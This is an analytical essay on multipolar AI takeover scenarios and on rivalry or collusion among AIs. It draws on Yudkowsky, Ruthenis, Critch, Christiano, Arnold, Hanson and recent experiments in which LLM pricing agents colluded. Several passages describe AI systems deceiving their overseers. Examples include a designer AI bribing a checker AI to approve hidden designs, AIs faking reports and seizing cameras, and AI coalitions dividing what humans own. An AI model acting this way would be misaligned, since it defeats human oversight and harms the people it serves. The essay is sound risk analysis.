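The Lag-Attack-Defense model assumes that AGIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. But war harms both sides, so two rivals can often both do better by agreeing on roughly what the war would have given them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein respond by citing James Fearon's work on why rational enemies sometimes fight anyway. Each side may have reason to lie about its strength, so that neither knows which terms to accept. Or one side may be unable to convincingly promise not to attack later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AGIs to have both problems. A weaker AGI would gain nothing by making concessions to the leader if the leader could accept them and then attack.

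Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, expects superintelligences to overcome these problems and leave humans out of their agreements. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he thinks that if humanity shared a world with twenty superintelligences that all had different goals, the obvious equilibrium would be for the twenty to cooperate with each other "but not with humanity".

He argues that a superintelligence might examine another's code, or reason about what that code probably contains, to work out whether the other would keep an agreement. Humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they could not take part in such agreements. By the same reasoning, people could not protect themselves for long by setting AIs against each other, because a group of sufficiently intelligent agents could behave like a single agent.

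Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that designs microscopic machines while another AI checks the designs for danger. Secretly, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve them, and the humans in charge learn nothing. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design. The checker, unlike the humans, can see that this system would divide the universe between the two AIs.

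If Yudkowsky is right, using AIs to check other AIs would fail just when the AIs became most dangerous. But his argument requires the AIs to predict one another very accurately. Yudkowsky stresses that nobody knows what goes on inside the enormous arrays of numbers that make up present models, and AIs would have to understand such arrays far better than people do. Even a perfect reading of another AI's code would not reveal whether it kept a second copy somewhere else, ready to break the agreement. His argument is therefore much stronger for superintelligences than for the AIs that will come before them.

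Thane Ruthenis reaches a similar conclusion from a more ordinary example in *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying*. Oligarchs who fear and hate each other still exploit the rest of the population together. Ruthenis thinks this happens because the powerful can communicate with one another much more easily than with the weak. They negotiate more often and more quickly, and each round gives them another chance to improve the deal for themselves.

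In Ruthenis's story, two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a small tribe. The nations are old enemies and have little against the tribe, so one of its members tries to play them off against each other, offering to help one lure the other into a trap in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, and the nation that receives it considers it seriously. But that nation meets with its enemy much more often than with the tribe, since the two are also discussing borders and trade, and it finds hints about the trap useful in these talks. Soon both nations know about the trap, which makes it less valuable, and the enemy makes a better offer than the tribe could. The two nations then divide the territory between them.

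The story is plausible, though history has examples on both sides. Britain and France each sought Indigenous allies in eighteenth-century North America, and Indigenous nations had more room to bargain while the two empires competed there. Critics of the view that AIs would combine against humans have compared AIs to lawyers. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer understand each other better than the defendant understands either, yet they do not usually conspire against the defendant. But lawyers work under courts and professional bodies that can punish them, and superintelligences might have no such authority above them.

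Ruthenis also describes how negotiating AIs could agree to create a successor whose goals were a weighted mixture of their own, and to give it all their resources. The successor would keep the peace and give each original AI a share of what that AI wanted. The world would then have a singleton, even though no AI had defeated the others.

### Rivals that fight or inform on one another

Other writers think that alliances among misaligned AIs would soon collapse. For an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, an AI whose goal is to turn it into pencils is as much of a threat as humanity is. The two might agree to share, but whichever became stronger would have an incentive to take the rest.

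One version of this argument imagines two AIs that are both planning to overthrow humanity and then fight each other. If both wait and build up their strength, each scores 50. If only one attacks the other early, it scores 51 and its victim scores 10. If both attack early, each scores 20. Attacking early is better whatever the other AI does, so both attack and score 20, although both would have scored 50 by waiting. The numbers are invented to produce this result, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky answers that superintelligences would see the problem as clearly as we do and find a way to avoid it.

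The pressure to act early may also grow with the number of AIs. If all the contenders are equally strong, an AI's chance of final victory is roughly

its chance of defeating humanity ÷ the number of contenders.

An AI has reason to wait if its chance of defeating humanity is growing faster than the number of contenders. If the contenders are multiplying faster, its best chance is to strike at once, even with very poor odds. Developers also replace their models regularly, so an AI that expected to be replaced by a version with slightly different goals would have little time to act. Such AIs might make many clumsy, failed attacks, which would give people plenty of warning before a serious one.

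AIs might also inform on each other. An AI that exposed a rival's plot could win people's trust and remove a competitor. If one AI came close to taking over, all the others would have a reason to help humans stop it. In a related objection, a reader commenting on *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, a copy of Ruthenis's essay on LessWrong, expected partly aligned AIs to form a natural coalition around their shared concern for humanity. The misaligned ones, the reader added, might form another in response.

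Rivalry of this kind would make a secret takeover harder. It would help humans keep control as long as they could check what the informing AIs told them and act on it without those AIs' help. Otherwise, humans would depend on the honesty of whichever AI they chose to believe.

Rivalry among AIs would keep humans safe only if the AIs trusted each other enough to avoid a ruinous war, but too little to combine against people. Binding agreements would make war less likely, but would also make it easier for the AIs to divide up what humans own. Such a balance is possible, since states have sometimes kept one for decades, to the benefit of smaller countries. But it would have to last while the AIs were getting better at making agreements. Even if it did, competition among the AIs might improve the terms offered to humans without giving humans anything to bargain with.

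### Do AI sellers compete or collude?

Researchers can observe AI agents in simulated markets, where sellers face a small version of the same choice. Customers benefit if the sellers compete and lose if they all keep prices high, but customers have no part in any understanding between the sellers. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues found that agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Small changes to the agents' instructions could substantially change how far above the competitive price they charged.

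Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how well this collusion survives when there are more sellers or different kinds of seller. Their agents used DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. In every round, each agent set a price, then saw its own sales and profit. Agents did not know how demand worked, but most could see their rivals' past prices. The experimenters made some agents patient by telling them to maximise profit over a long period, and made others short-sighted.

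| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted LLM agents | about 0% |
| Two patient LLM agents | 22% |
| Three patient LLM agents | 36% |
| Four patient LLM agents | 11% |
| Five patient LLM agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM agent | 10% |
| Two LLM agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient LLM agent and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
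| A larger and a smaller LLM agent, both patient | 21% |

Much of this supports the hope that rivals will restrain each other. Collusion almost disappeared with five sellers, and an LLM agent could not establish collusion with a simpler program that learned by trial and error. But adding a third seller raised prices, so more competitors did not always help. The larger model also set a high price first and the smaller one followed, which suggests that AIs could cooperate even if some were much more capable than others.

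Sellers can charge high prices without having reached an understanding. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who cheats. To test for punishment, they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's prices in the copy and the original. If both sellers were charging 1.81 and one dropped to 1.63, a rival that also dropped to 1.63 would have matched the full cut. A seller maximizing only its immediate profit would lower its price by about 30% to 40% as much, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

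Tran and Yu trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different opponents. After training against a seller that copied its last price, the model kept its own price high and did not react to cuts. After training against a seller that kept undercutting it, the model learned to match cuts in full. When Tran and Yu paired each trained agent with a copy of itself, both pairs earned about 96% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. An observer could not have told from those profits that only the pair that matched cuts was enforcing the high price. Even that enforcement was fragile, since a 10% cut was unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

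Tran and Yu also tested nine pricing agents that had instructions but no special training, and only one punished cheating. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Others kept prices high out of crude habit, and behaved differently when the researchers merely multiplied all the prices by ten. These results weaken earlier evidence of collusion that relied on what agents wrote. They also give us reason not to assume that AIs have conspired whenever people end up worse off.

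These experiments cannot show what superintelligences would do. The agents influenced each other only through the market and could not inspect one another's code, sign contracts or negotiate at length, the abilities that Yudkowsky and Ruthenis think would matter most. Many of the models were also small. It is unclear whether more capable agents collude more. The one untrained agent that punished cheating used GPT-5.2, a relatively strong model, but in a separate trading market the newer GPT-5.5 behaved almost exactly as a competitive trader should. But agents can get better at colluding. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically improving the agents' instructions made their collusion more stable, and the agents continued to collude in new markets.

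Keppo and colleagues also found that agents using another model, GPT-5-mini, responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. A regulator could require such instructions, at least while agents follow them. That would be human control in the full sense, but it would come from people's ability to instruct the agents, regardless of how many were competing.

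## Critch's Production Web: catastrophe with no dominant AI

A regulator who tells pricing agents to stop colluding must be able to check whether they obey. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines an economy in which nobody can make such checks any more. He tells several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. Most are versions of the Production Web.

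### From management software to an economy without people

In Critch's story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing software companies turn it into a "management assistant". The assistant reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them, and some firms soon even replace their chief executives with it. Firms that keep slower human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

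Firms that have automated most of their decisions can negotiate faster, and they come to trade mainly with one another. Some of them, in materials, property, construction and utilities, do business with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site and electricity. Together these firms form the production web, which makes everything it needs to keep operating. One of them develops an AI software engineer that can improve the management software, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

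For a while people are better off, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But the web becomes harder to supervise. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail to audit. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can win a court case against the companies, because competition law is based mainly on consumer welfare, and consumers are doing well.

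Eventually everyone realises that the firms' goals conflict with human survival. By then the firms' facilities are everywhere, heavily defended and essential to people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The firms no longer have to please humans, and less and less of what they do benefits humans. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, which people need and machines do not.

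*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the story with a less certain ending. People have to agree on when and how to stop the web by force. At best, they shut it down and then live through decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, they fight a war against the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

In both versions, people lose control well before they lose anything else. This happens when boards and regulators can no longer understand the firms well enough to correct them, while living standards are still rising. No firm or AI ever controls the others.

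Critch and Russell compare the production web to the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate. They also mention the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. Both are real cases of harm without a single culprit, but neither is a precedent for an economy that has no use for people. The oil industry still sells to people and pays human owners, and after the flash crash people stepped in and reversed the damage.

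### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

Critch uses the story to introduce what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the rest keep walking and that person catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

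To show that the Production Web works in the same way, Critch retells the story with the parts rearranged, and each version has the same ending. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind.

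The fastest version takes about two years. The main actors are programs that arrange deals between businesses and take a cut in digital currency. They win people over with free houses and favourable news, then build factories that build more factories. Three of them start to cover the Earth with these factories and agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. The agreement does nothing for the humans who live there.

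In Critch's account, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going. If one firm slows down so that its managers can understand what it is doing, its customers and suppliers move to faster firms. Shutting down a dangerous AI has much the same effect, because a competitor takes over its business. Critch therefore thinks aligning or switching off one system or company would not be enough. It could even be harder than changing the rules for everyone, just as it can be harder to persuade one person to leave a group going to a restaurant than to persuade the whole group to skip it.

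Critch recommends working on both the agents and the process, and thinks both are arguably necessary. Developers could give every AI a strong aversion to pushing humans aside, and governments or industries could reduce the pressure to compete. He also notes that some of these processes are good, such as a market in which organisations compete to supply better regulation.

Another of Critch's stories shows that a person can carry out a step without controlling the result. Two countries build systems to detect an attack, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. Then a system malfunctions. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in the other they give false information to human officers, who retaliate as their governments have publicly instructed them to. Everyone dies in both versions, because the danger comes from the countries' threats to annihilate each other.

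The general idea is sound, and researchers have applied it to current AI agents. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a paper on groups of agents that overuse a shared resource, attributes the failure to the cumulative effect of many actions rather than to any single one. It is less clear that the Production Web itself would be robust. Critch chose the ending of every version, so the similarity of the endings is not evidence that the real economy would end up the same way. A reader objected that the stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and their customers can turn against them.

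### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, raised a more basic difficulty in the comments below the essay. Critch describes firms that aim, roughly, at "maximizing production". Christiano asked why any firm would have that goal if its AI served its shareholders, who want air to breathe and dividends that they can spend on homes, safety and their children's future.

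Christiano accepted most of the story's economics. He agreed that a firm whose AI was loyal to its owners would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition might lead it to reinvest nearly all its income for a long time. But the firm's resources would still belong to its shareholders, and a loyal AI would hand them over on request. Christiano therefore asked at what point the firm uses its resources against its owners' interests.

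Christiano asked the same question at each later step. If a board worried that it no longer understood the company, he argued, a loyal AI chief executive would explain the situation. It would also want human help in avoiding a disaster that no firm's owners wanted. If food and oxygen ran short, loyal AIs would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. Humans already trade and compete, and most of what they produce eventually becomes something that somebody wants. He could not see why this would change if loyal AIs did the trading.

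One possible answer is that firms which spend anything on humans will lose to firms which spend nothing. Christiano replied that this would happen extremely slowly. Suppose that the economy as a whole reinvests 99% of its income, while one group of people reinvests 95% and lives on the rest. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the group's share of it would have fallen by about half. The loss could be smaller still. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, then

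new share ÷ old share = G^(s/S − 1),

where G is the growth of the economy, s is the group's rate of reinvestment and S is the average rate. With Christiano's numbers the result is about 0.69, so the group loses less than a third of its share while becoming almost 7,000 times richer. A group that reinvested only half its income would end up with about 1% of its original share, but would still be about a hundred times richer than it was at the start.

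A shrinking share is dangerous mainly if others can use their larger shares to take what the group has. Christiano therefore thought competition was most likely to do harm through war or insecure property, and that the story should be about those.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that governments would also have loyal AI advisers, which would warn national leaders that unregulated firms were about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. A handful of governments control much of the world's economy, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons. He thought they were few enough to strike a bargain, unless AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

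### Critch's answer

Critch replied that he thought of alignment as a matter of degree, whereas Christiano treated it as something an AI either has or lacks. Small shortfalls can add up over many decisions. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what people cared about, about 37% would be left after ten thousand decisions and practically nothing after a million. This arithmetic holds only if nobody corrects the errors, so Critch also had to explain why people would stop correcting them.

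In Critch's example, a company's AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and each meeting brings its decisions closer to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, and it begins to lose business. The board tells the AI to act without the meetings. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every other board does the same while wishing that the rest would stop. The boards fail to agree to slow down, and Critch points out that antitrust law may hinder such an agreement.

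In this example, people lose control through instructions that an AI faithfully obeys. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists misalignment separately from "gradual aligned AGI takeover", which is a form of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Christiano considered the AI in the boardroom a textbook case of misalignment, because it kept the board happy from day to day while moving further and further from what the board really wanted. He thought the same of an AI that took people's property and would not return it when they asked. He said alignment research exists to prevent exactly this behavior, so the story did not show that disaster could still happen after people solved alignment.

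Critch then gave a different example, in which two cultures both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency and power grows up inside one of them. It makes its host more productive, and the other culture copies it to keep up. The two subcultures cooperate with each other better than their hosts do, and eventually take over both cultures. Christiano asked why the subculture would have an advantage, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the long term. He also doubted that the two subcultures would cooperate so well. If the United States and China each had a widget industry, an American firm that gave its designs to Chinese firms would lose money, so competition would eliminate that kind of cooperation. Critch suggested that automated firms might agree to charge each other lower prices, but he did not produce the worked example that Christiano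 wanted, so the objection about cooperation stands.

### Failed coordination, failed alignment or both

A reader of the exchange suspected that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is to check an AI. If a small team could do it in a couple of days, a board that skipped the check under pressure from competitors would mainly need an agreement with them. If a check took a large part of the time and effort that went into training the AI, Christiano's description of the AI as plainly misaligned would be more convincing, and an agreement to hold more meetings would do little good. The reader guessed that Critch had the first situation in mind and that Christiano expected checks to become much harder as AIs became more capable.

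Christiano's own story of a runaway automated economy fits this guess. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), people can no longer follow what their AIs are doing, so they judge them by results. Early on, an investment adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that all seems well. People respond with penalties, more auditors and more cameras, and visible problems disappear. But the AIs have learned to make things look good to the people who judge them. Eventually they seize the cameras and the data, and the reports are perfect even though humans are dead or powerless.

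Every machine in this story is misaligned, so better alignment would prevent the disaster. Competition also contributes, because for years after the system starts to frighten people, they could still shut it down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, so none does. Rohin Shah, who summarised both stories for a newsletter, wrote that each needs a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that neither story would be very plausible if people largely fixed either problem. Critch agreed, and he and Shah differed mostly about which problem new researchers should work on.

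In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that are mixed together in the exchange. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both can gain from an agreement. But an agreement doesn't help against an opponent that only wants to grow. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that burn up each galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wants to use a galaxy for something else has to match this waste or fall behind, and the locusts have no reason to bargain. Critch's boards are in the first situation, since they all wish they could slow down, while his power-seeking subcultures belong to the second.

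Christiano's objection relies on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever makes their rivals successful and then spend the gains differently. Carlsmith lists several ways this could fail. For example, good agents might refuse to lie or cause suffering, and they have fragile human bodies to protect. No one knows how much these handicaps matter. Christiano's calculation suggests that keeping people alive and comfortable would cost little, at least while property is secure.

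If Christiano is right, shareholders keep control of the automated economy because their AIs are loyal, and they would keep it just as well if one firm owned everything. His argument also doesn't address what shareholders want or what happens to people who own no shares.

Critch took up the first of these questions in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). By then he thought there was a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGIs and die out as a result. He saw a further 50% chance that people would keep those AGIs obedient but still die out by about 2050, after gradually handing the economy over to machines. He expected between 1% and 10% of people to accept this outcome willingly, some because they regard AI as humanity's rightful successor. These people could gain power by automating faster than others, and obedient AIs would carry out their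 wishes as well as everyone else's.

This offers an answer to Christiano's question, since a firm might use its resources against humanity because its owner wants it to. But Critch's evidence about such people comes from his conversations with hundreds of colleagues, and his percentages are personal forecasts. A reader replied that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. The reader thought the harder task would be agreeing that the danger was real and on what to do about it. Critch's remedy is to protect industries that serve people's needs, such as healthcare, farming and education. When asked how people could maintain that protection without economic, political or military power, he conceded that they would have to keep some of that power.

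A newer story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a world that grants robots legal rights out of concern for their welfare. The robots join unions, earn money and outnumber human voters. Solar panels become more profitable than crops, so they replace farmland in one region after another, and most people starve although nobody set out to kill them. Making every robot serve its owner faithfully would not help, because very few humans still own the machines and many robots own themselves.

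### Arnold's gentler transition

Raymond Arnold, who writes online as Raemon, asks what would happen if the arrival of advanced AI went fairly well. His essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) makes these assumptions:

- Governments cannot agree to halt AI or to control its development worldwide.
- Superintelligent AIs are moderately likely to be somewhat kind.
- Experiments on AIs of nearly human ability teach developers a fair amount about slightly superhuman ones.
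- People gain more control over superhuman AIs and use them to build defences against any AI that tries to improve itself explosively.
- Nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

He also grants that the Earth starts out as a protected zone and that something like property rights exists. Even so, he guesses that most biological humans would be gone 10 to 80 years later. They might die suddenly, dwindle away, become uploads without clearly having agreed to it, or have to give up their humanity faster than they would like.

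Arnold expects the protection to fail eventually. The AIs would give up little by leaving the Earth alone while the solar system has plenty of unused matter and energy, but they would give up more as these run out. AIs would also think and act hundreds or thousands of times faster than people, so a few human decades could contain thousands of years of their history. Whatever kindness the first AIs had would need to last through all of it. He assumes that selection would work against this, because AIs that grab more resources can make more copies of themselves. He takes this largely from Robin Hanson, who has described an economy of copied minds in detail.

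Arnold illustrates the temptation with the computer game Factorio, in which a stranded traveller builds factories on an alien planet to get home. He tried not to harm the native creatures. When the only oil he could find lay under one of their colonies, he spent a long time finding oil elsewhere. Later, creatures from a small camp kept attacking one of his mines, and he noticed that wiping out the camp had begun to seem merciful. He recognises that a game built around such conflicts is weak evidence, so he adds real cases such as the European division of Africa. A reader pointed out that humans carried out those conquests. People who controlled powerful AIs might do the same to everybody else, even if selection never made the AIs greedier.

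Arnold says he has "tons of model uncertainty" and does not claim that everyone obviously dies. He thinks his starting assumptions and the figure of 80 years are both unrealistically hopeful. He wants to challenge people who expect a decentralised world to muddle through. Superintelligent AIs might see the danger and agree on a permanent safeguard, which he would count as a solution. But they would have to do so while the AIs that cared about people were still powerful enough to enforce it.

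One reader replied that nobody has convincingly described how such a powerful safeguard would lead to a good future either. The reader argued that someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could not have planned for nuclear weapons or the internet, and that trying to plan in detail might have made things worse. Arnold largely agreed, but thought people could still rule out some plans in advance.

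A shorter comment raises a stronger objection to the forecast itself. The commenter argued that if a region of space can be defended against any attacker, people who fall behind lose the chance to settle the rest of the universe, but they survive. The commenter doubted that a perfect defence was possible, but added that an imperfect one would be enough if the region was not worth the trouble of taking. This may well be true of the Earth, which is a very small part of the solar system. Arnold thinks defence could have the advantage at first, but would probably fail against whoever had first collected the resources of whole stars and galaxies. Even light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so that part of his argument supports a forecast of centuries better than one of decades. If people did survive behind such a defence, AIs would probably be running it, and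 people would control their own planet only as long as those AIs obeyed them.

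## Hanson's economy of copied minds: AI agents paid only what they cost to run

Arnold takes his view of selection among AIs largely from Robin Hanson, the economist who doubts that a single AI could outgrow all its rivals. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by vast numbers of artificial minds, with no single mind in charge. These minds compete so hard that most earn little more than they cost to run. Humans live comfortably on what they own but have no work and little influence.

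The workers in this economy are brain emulations, or "ems". To make one, engineers would scan a human brain in fine detail and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. If the model were good enough, the em would behave like the original person and could do the same job. The engineers would not need to know how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works.

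Hanson assumed that ems would arrive long before other kinds of human-level AI. In *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an io9 interview from before the book came out, he estimated that ordinary AI research would need two to four centuries to match people in most areas. That estimate now looks too long, since language models already do a great deal of skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. But his argument about wages depends only on workers being capable and cheap to copy. In a 2016 review of the book for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan complained that Hanson greatly overstated the difference between ems and AI in general.

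An employer could train one em and copy it a million times. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the thousand or so most productive people, and most work to be done by temporary copies that last a few hours. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware time as an em that works for eight hours and then rests for sixteen.

### Why pay falls to the cost of a copy

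Suppose that a certain kind of legal work pays $50 an hour and employs 1,000 people. A digital lawyer who does it equally well costs $2 an hour to run, including hardware, electricity and cooling. Anyone who adds a copy gains $48 an hour, so people keep adding copies. But clients buy more legal work only if it gets cheaper. If they always spend $50,000 an hour in total, then

pay per hour = $50,000 ÷ number of workers.

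| Workers | Pay per hour | Cost of running a copy | Gain from each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50 | $2 | $48 |
| 5,000 | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| 10,000 | $5 | $2 | $3 |
| 25,000 | $2 | $2 | nothing |

Once there are 25,000 copies, nobody gains by adding another. Clients get 25 times as much legal work for the same money, and the human lawyers, who cannot live on $2 an hour, have left the profession. If clients' total spending changed as prices fell, the number of copies would be different, but pay would still fall to about $2 an hour.

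Two dollars an hour is a subsistence wage for this lawyer because it just covers the cost of running the lawyer. Talent would not raise the wage much. Brilliant human lawyers earn more than average ones because they are rare, but copying makes the best lawyer as plentiful as any other. In a passage from the book that Caplan quotes in another Econlib post, Hanson writes that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do, since lawyers would no longer be more expensive than janitors.

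Hanson gave io9 a fuller formula:

wage = cost of running the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of copies) + whatever it takes to attract a second competitor.

Training adds little to the hourly cost of each worker if there are many copies. If training cost $10 million and the copies worked a total of 50 million hours, it would add 20 cents an hour. A monopoly markup could add much more. A company that controlled every copy of the only capable digital lawyer could stop at 5,000 copies and keep charging $10 an hour. Pay falls to the cost of running a copy only if at least two parties can supply similar workers and do not collude.

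In the book, Hanson predicts that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once employers could choose among ems of 1,000 different people and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. In the example, that would be at most about $8 an hour. Bayesian Investor's review *The Age of Em* (2016) asks whether wages "somewhat close" to subsistence means 50% above it or 1%. The difference would matter greatly to an em, but a human who needed $15 an hour to live could not compete at either wage.

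The result also depends on enough ems being willing to make copies that will earn so little. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considers a contract lawyer who has become an em, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have to find its own job and might start life in debt for its brain and body. She agrees if she thinks the copy would still find its life worth living. Many ems might refuse, but the few who accepted would keep making copies until pay fell to the lowest level they could accept. Lawyers who held out for more would lose their work, and a large fraction of the profession might consist of copies of one person.

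Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who were content with hard lives and low pay, since their copies would be most likely to repay the loans. Hanson doesn't expect copies to become as poor as possible, because some leisure makes workers productive enough to cover its cost. Caplan thinks Hanson underestimates how strange the survivors would be. He asks why employers who could choose anyone wouldn't mostly copy humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Most of the book's details about em society would then be wrong, because they rest on how ordinary humans behave. But if Caplan is right, low wages are more likely, because such workers would be even less inclined to hold out for more.

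Ems could also try to limit competition among themselves, or governments could set a minimum wage for them. Hanson expects a minimum wage to drive business to places without one and to tempt employers to run hidden copies. Preventing that everywhere would take strong global coordination and extensive surveillance.

### When computing power is scarce

A shortage of computers would keep the price of AI work high, but it would not make the AI workers richer. Suppose there are only enough computers for 5,000 digital lawyers. Each lawyer can earn $10 an hour, and the hardware and power for each cost $2 an hour to supply. A lawyer who rented a computer for $2 would keep $8, so many more copies would want one and would bid the rent up to about $10. The copies would then earn only enough to subsist, and the owners of the computers would receive the extra $8.

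A copy that owned its computer would keep the $8, but it would earn that money as an owner and could get the same amount by leasing the machine to another copy. High rents would also encourage companies to build more computers, which would bring the rent back down towards $2 unless something else ran short, such as electricity, land or chipmaking equipment. In that case, part of the gain would go to the owners of whatever was scarce. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about human workers, with physical capital as the likely shortage at first and land and energy in the long run.

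In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson expects cheap machine workers to earn much the same wages whether they are slaves, illegal residents, free minds who face eviction if they miss the rent, or free minds whose creditors can repossess them. He also thinks slavery would bring little profit, because a worker who earns only enough to stay running has nothing left for an owner to take.

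### The price of AI work today

Today's AI agents earn nothing. Customers pay the company that runs the model, and the company pays for chips, electricity and staff. The closest thing to an em's wage is therefore the price of an AI's work, which we can compare with the cost of running the model.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its running costs and potential revenue for one day in February 2025. At a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, running its models cost about $87,000. The same use would have brought in about $562,000, more than six times the running cost, if every user had paid the full price of its R1 model. DeepSeek noted that its actual revenue was much lower, partly because many people used its models for free. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80%, saying it had found a cheaper way to run the same model.

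The price cut fits Hanson's mechanism, since a fall in running costs led to a fall in price. But DeepSeek's figures show that a list price can still be well above running costs, so the price of AI work had not yet fallen to the cost of running a copy. This gap is consistent with the mechanism, because a developer also has to pay for research and training, and only a few companies can build the best models. Copying is already much as Hanson imagined, and easier in one respect. A company that wants a thousand more copies of its model needs only the hardware, and does not have to find a mind that agrees to be copied.

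### Rich humans on the margins

Hanson expects the em economy to grow very fast because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines. He also extrapolates from two earlier speedups. Growth became about 250 times faster when farming replaced hunting, and it has since become about 60 times faster again, with world output now doubling about every 15 years instead of every 900. Another speedup in that range would give a doubling time of three weeks to three months, though Hanson's own range is a week to a month. Two speedups are weak evidence for the size of a third, so the argument about factories is stronger.

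Humans would have to stop working, but Hanson expects them to get rich as a group because they would own land, companies and computers. Suppose the economy doubled ten times while the human share of all wealth fell from 100% to 1%. The economy would be about 1,000 times as large, so humans would be about ten times as rich as before. If the economy doubled every month, this would take ten months. People who owned nothing except their ability to work would not share in these gains, and might have to live on charity. Hanson therefore advises people to acquire other assets before ems arrive.

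The labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than owners, would rise in this economy. Today, a high labour share suggests that owners depend on people's work, but in the em economy the workers would be ems, so a high share would give humans no leverage.

Hanson thinks it "quite unlikely" that an AI would grow explosively in one small place and take over the world. In *AI Risk Again*, a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that such an AI would have to keep its key innovation from every competitor while it grew, and solve the enormous problem of coordinating its own parts. But he does not conclude that humans would run the em economy. His book describes them as "marginal" to it, and his 1994 essay had already warned people who did not want to be copied that they might leave a "rich but marginalized lineage".

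One reason is speed. A typical em would think about 1,000 times as fast as a human, so it would experience more than 80 years in the month a human parliament spent on a bill. Hanson expects fast machine minds to take over key positions of authority and displace slow human committees and regulators.

Elections would not help humans much either. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly. Anyone who could afford the hardware could create more voters. He considers it feasible to weight votes by speed instead. If humans voted under the same rule, a typical em would have about 1,000 times the voting power of a human. Hanson expects the politics of em cities to revolve around shifting coalitions of clans, each made up of the copies of one original human.

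In his 2023 essay, Hanson compares AIs with large organisations. This comparison is more optimistic about control, but it concerns owners' control of their investments. He roughly measures how badly people control an organisation by how much its leaders take for themselves at the expense of owners, customers and others. Competition keeps this amount tolerable today. Slow humans might find AI-run ventures harder to supervise, but Hanson thinks they could afford to lose two or four times as much. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but humans "as a whole would do fine" as long as each venture was a small part of the economy.

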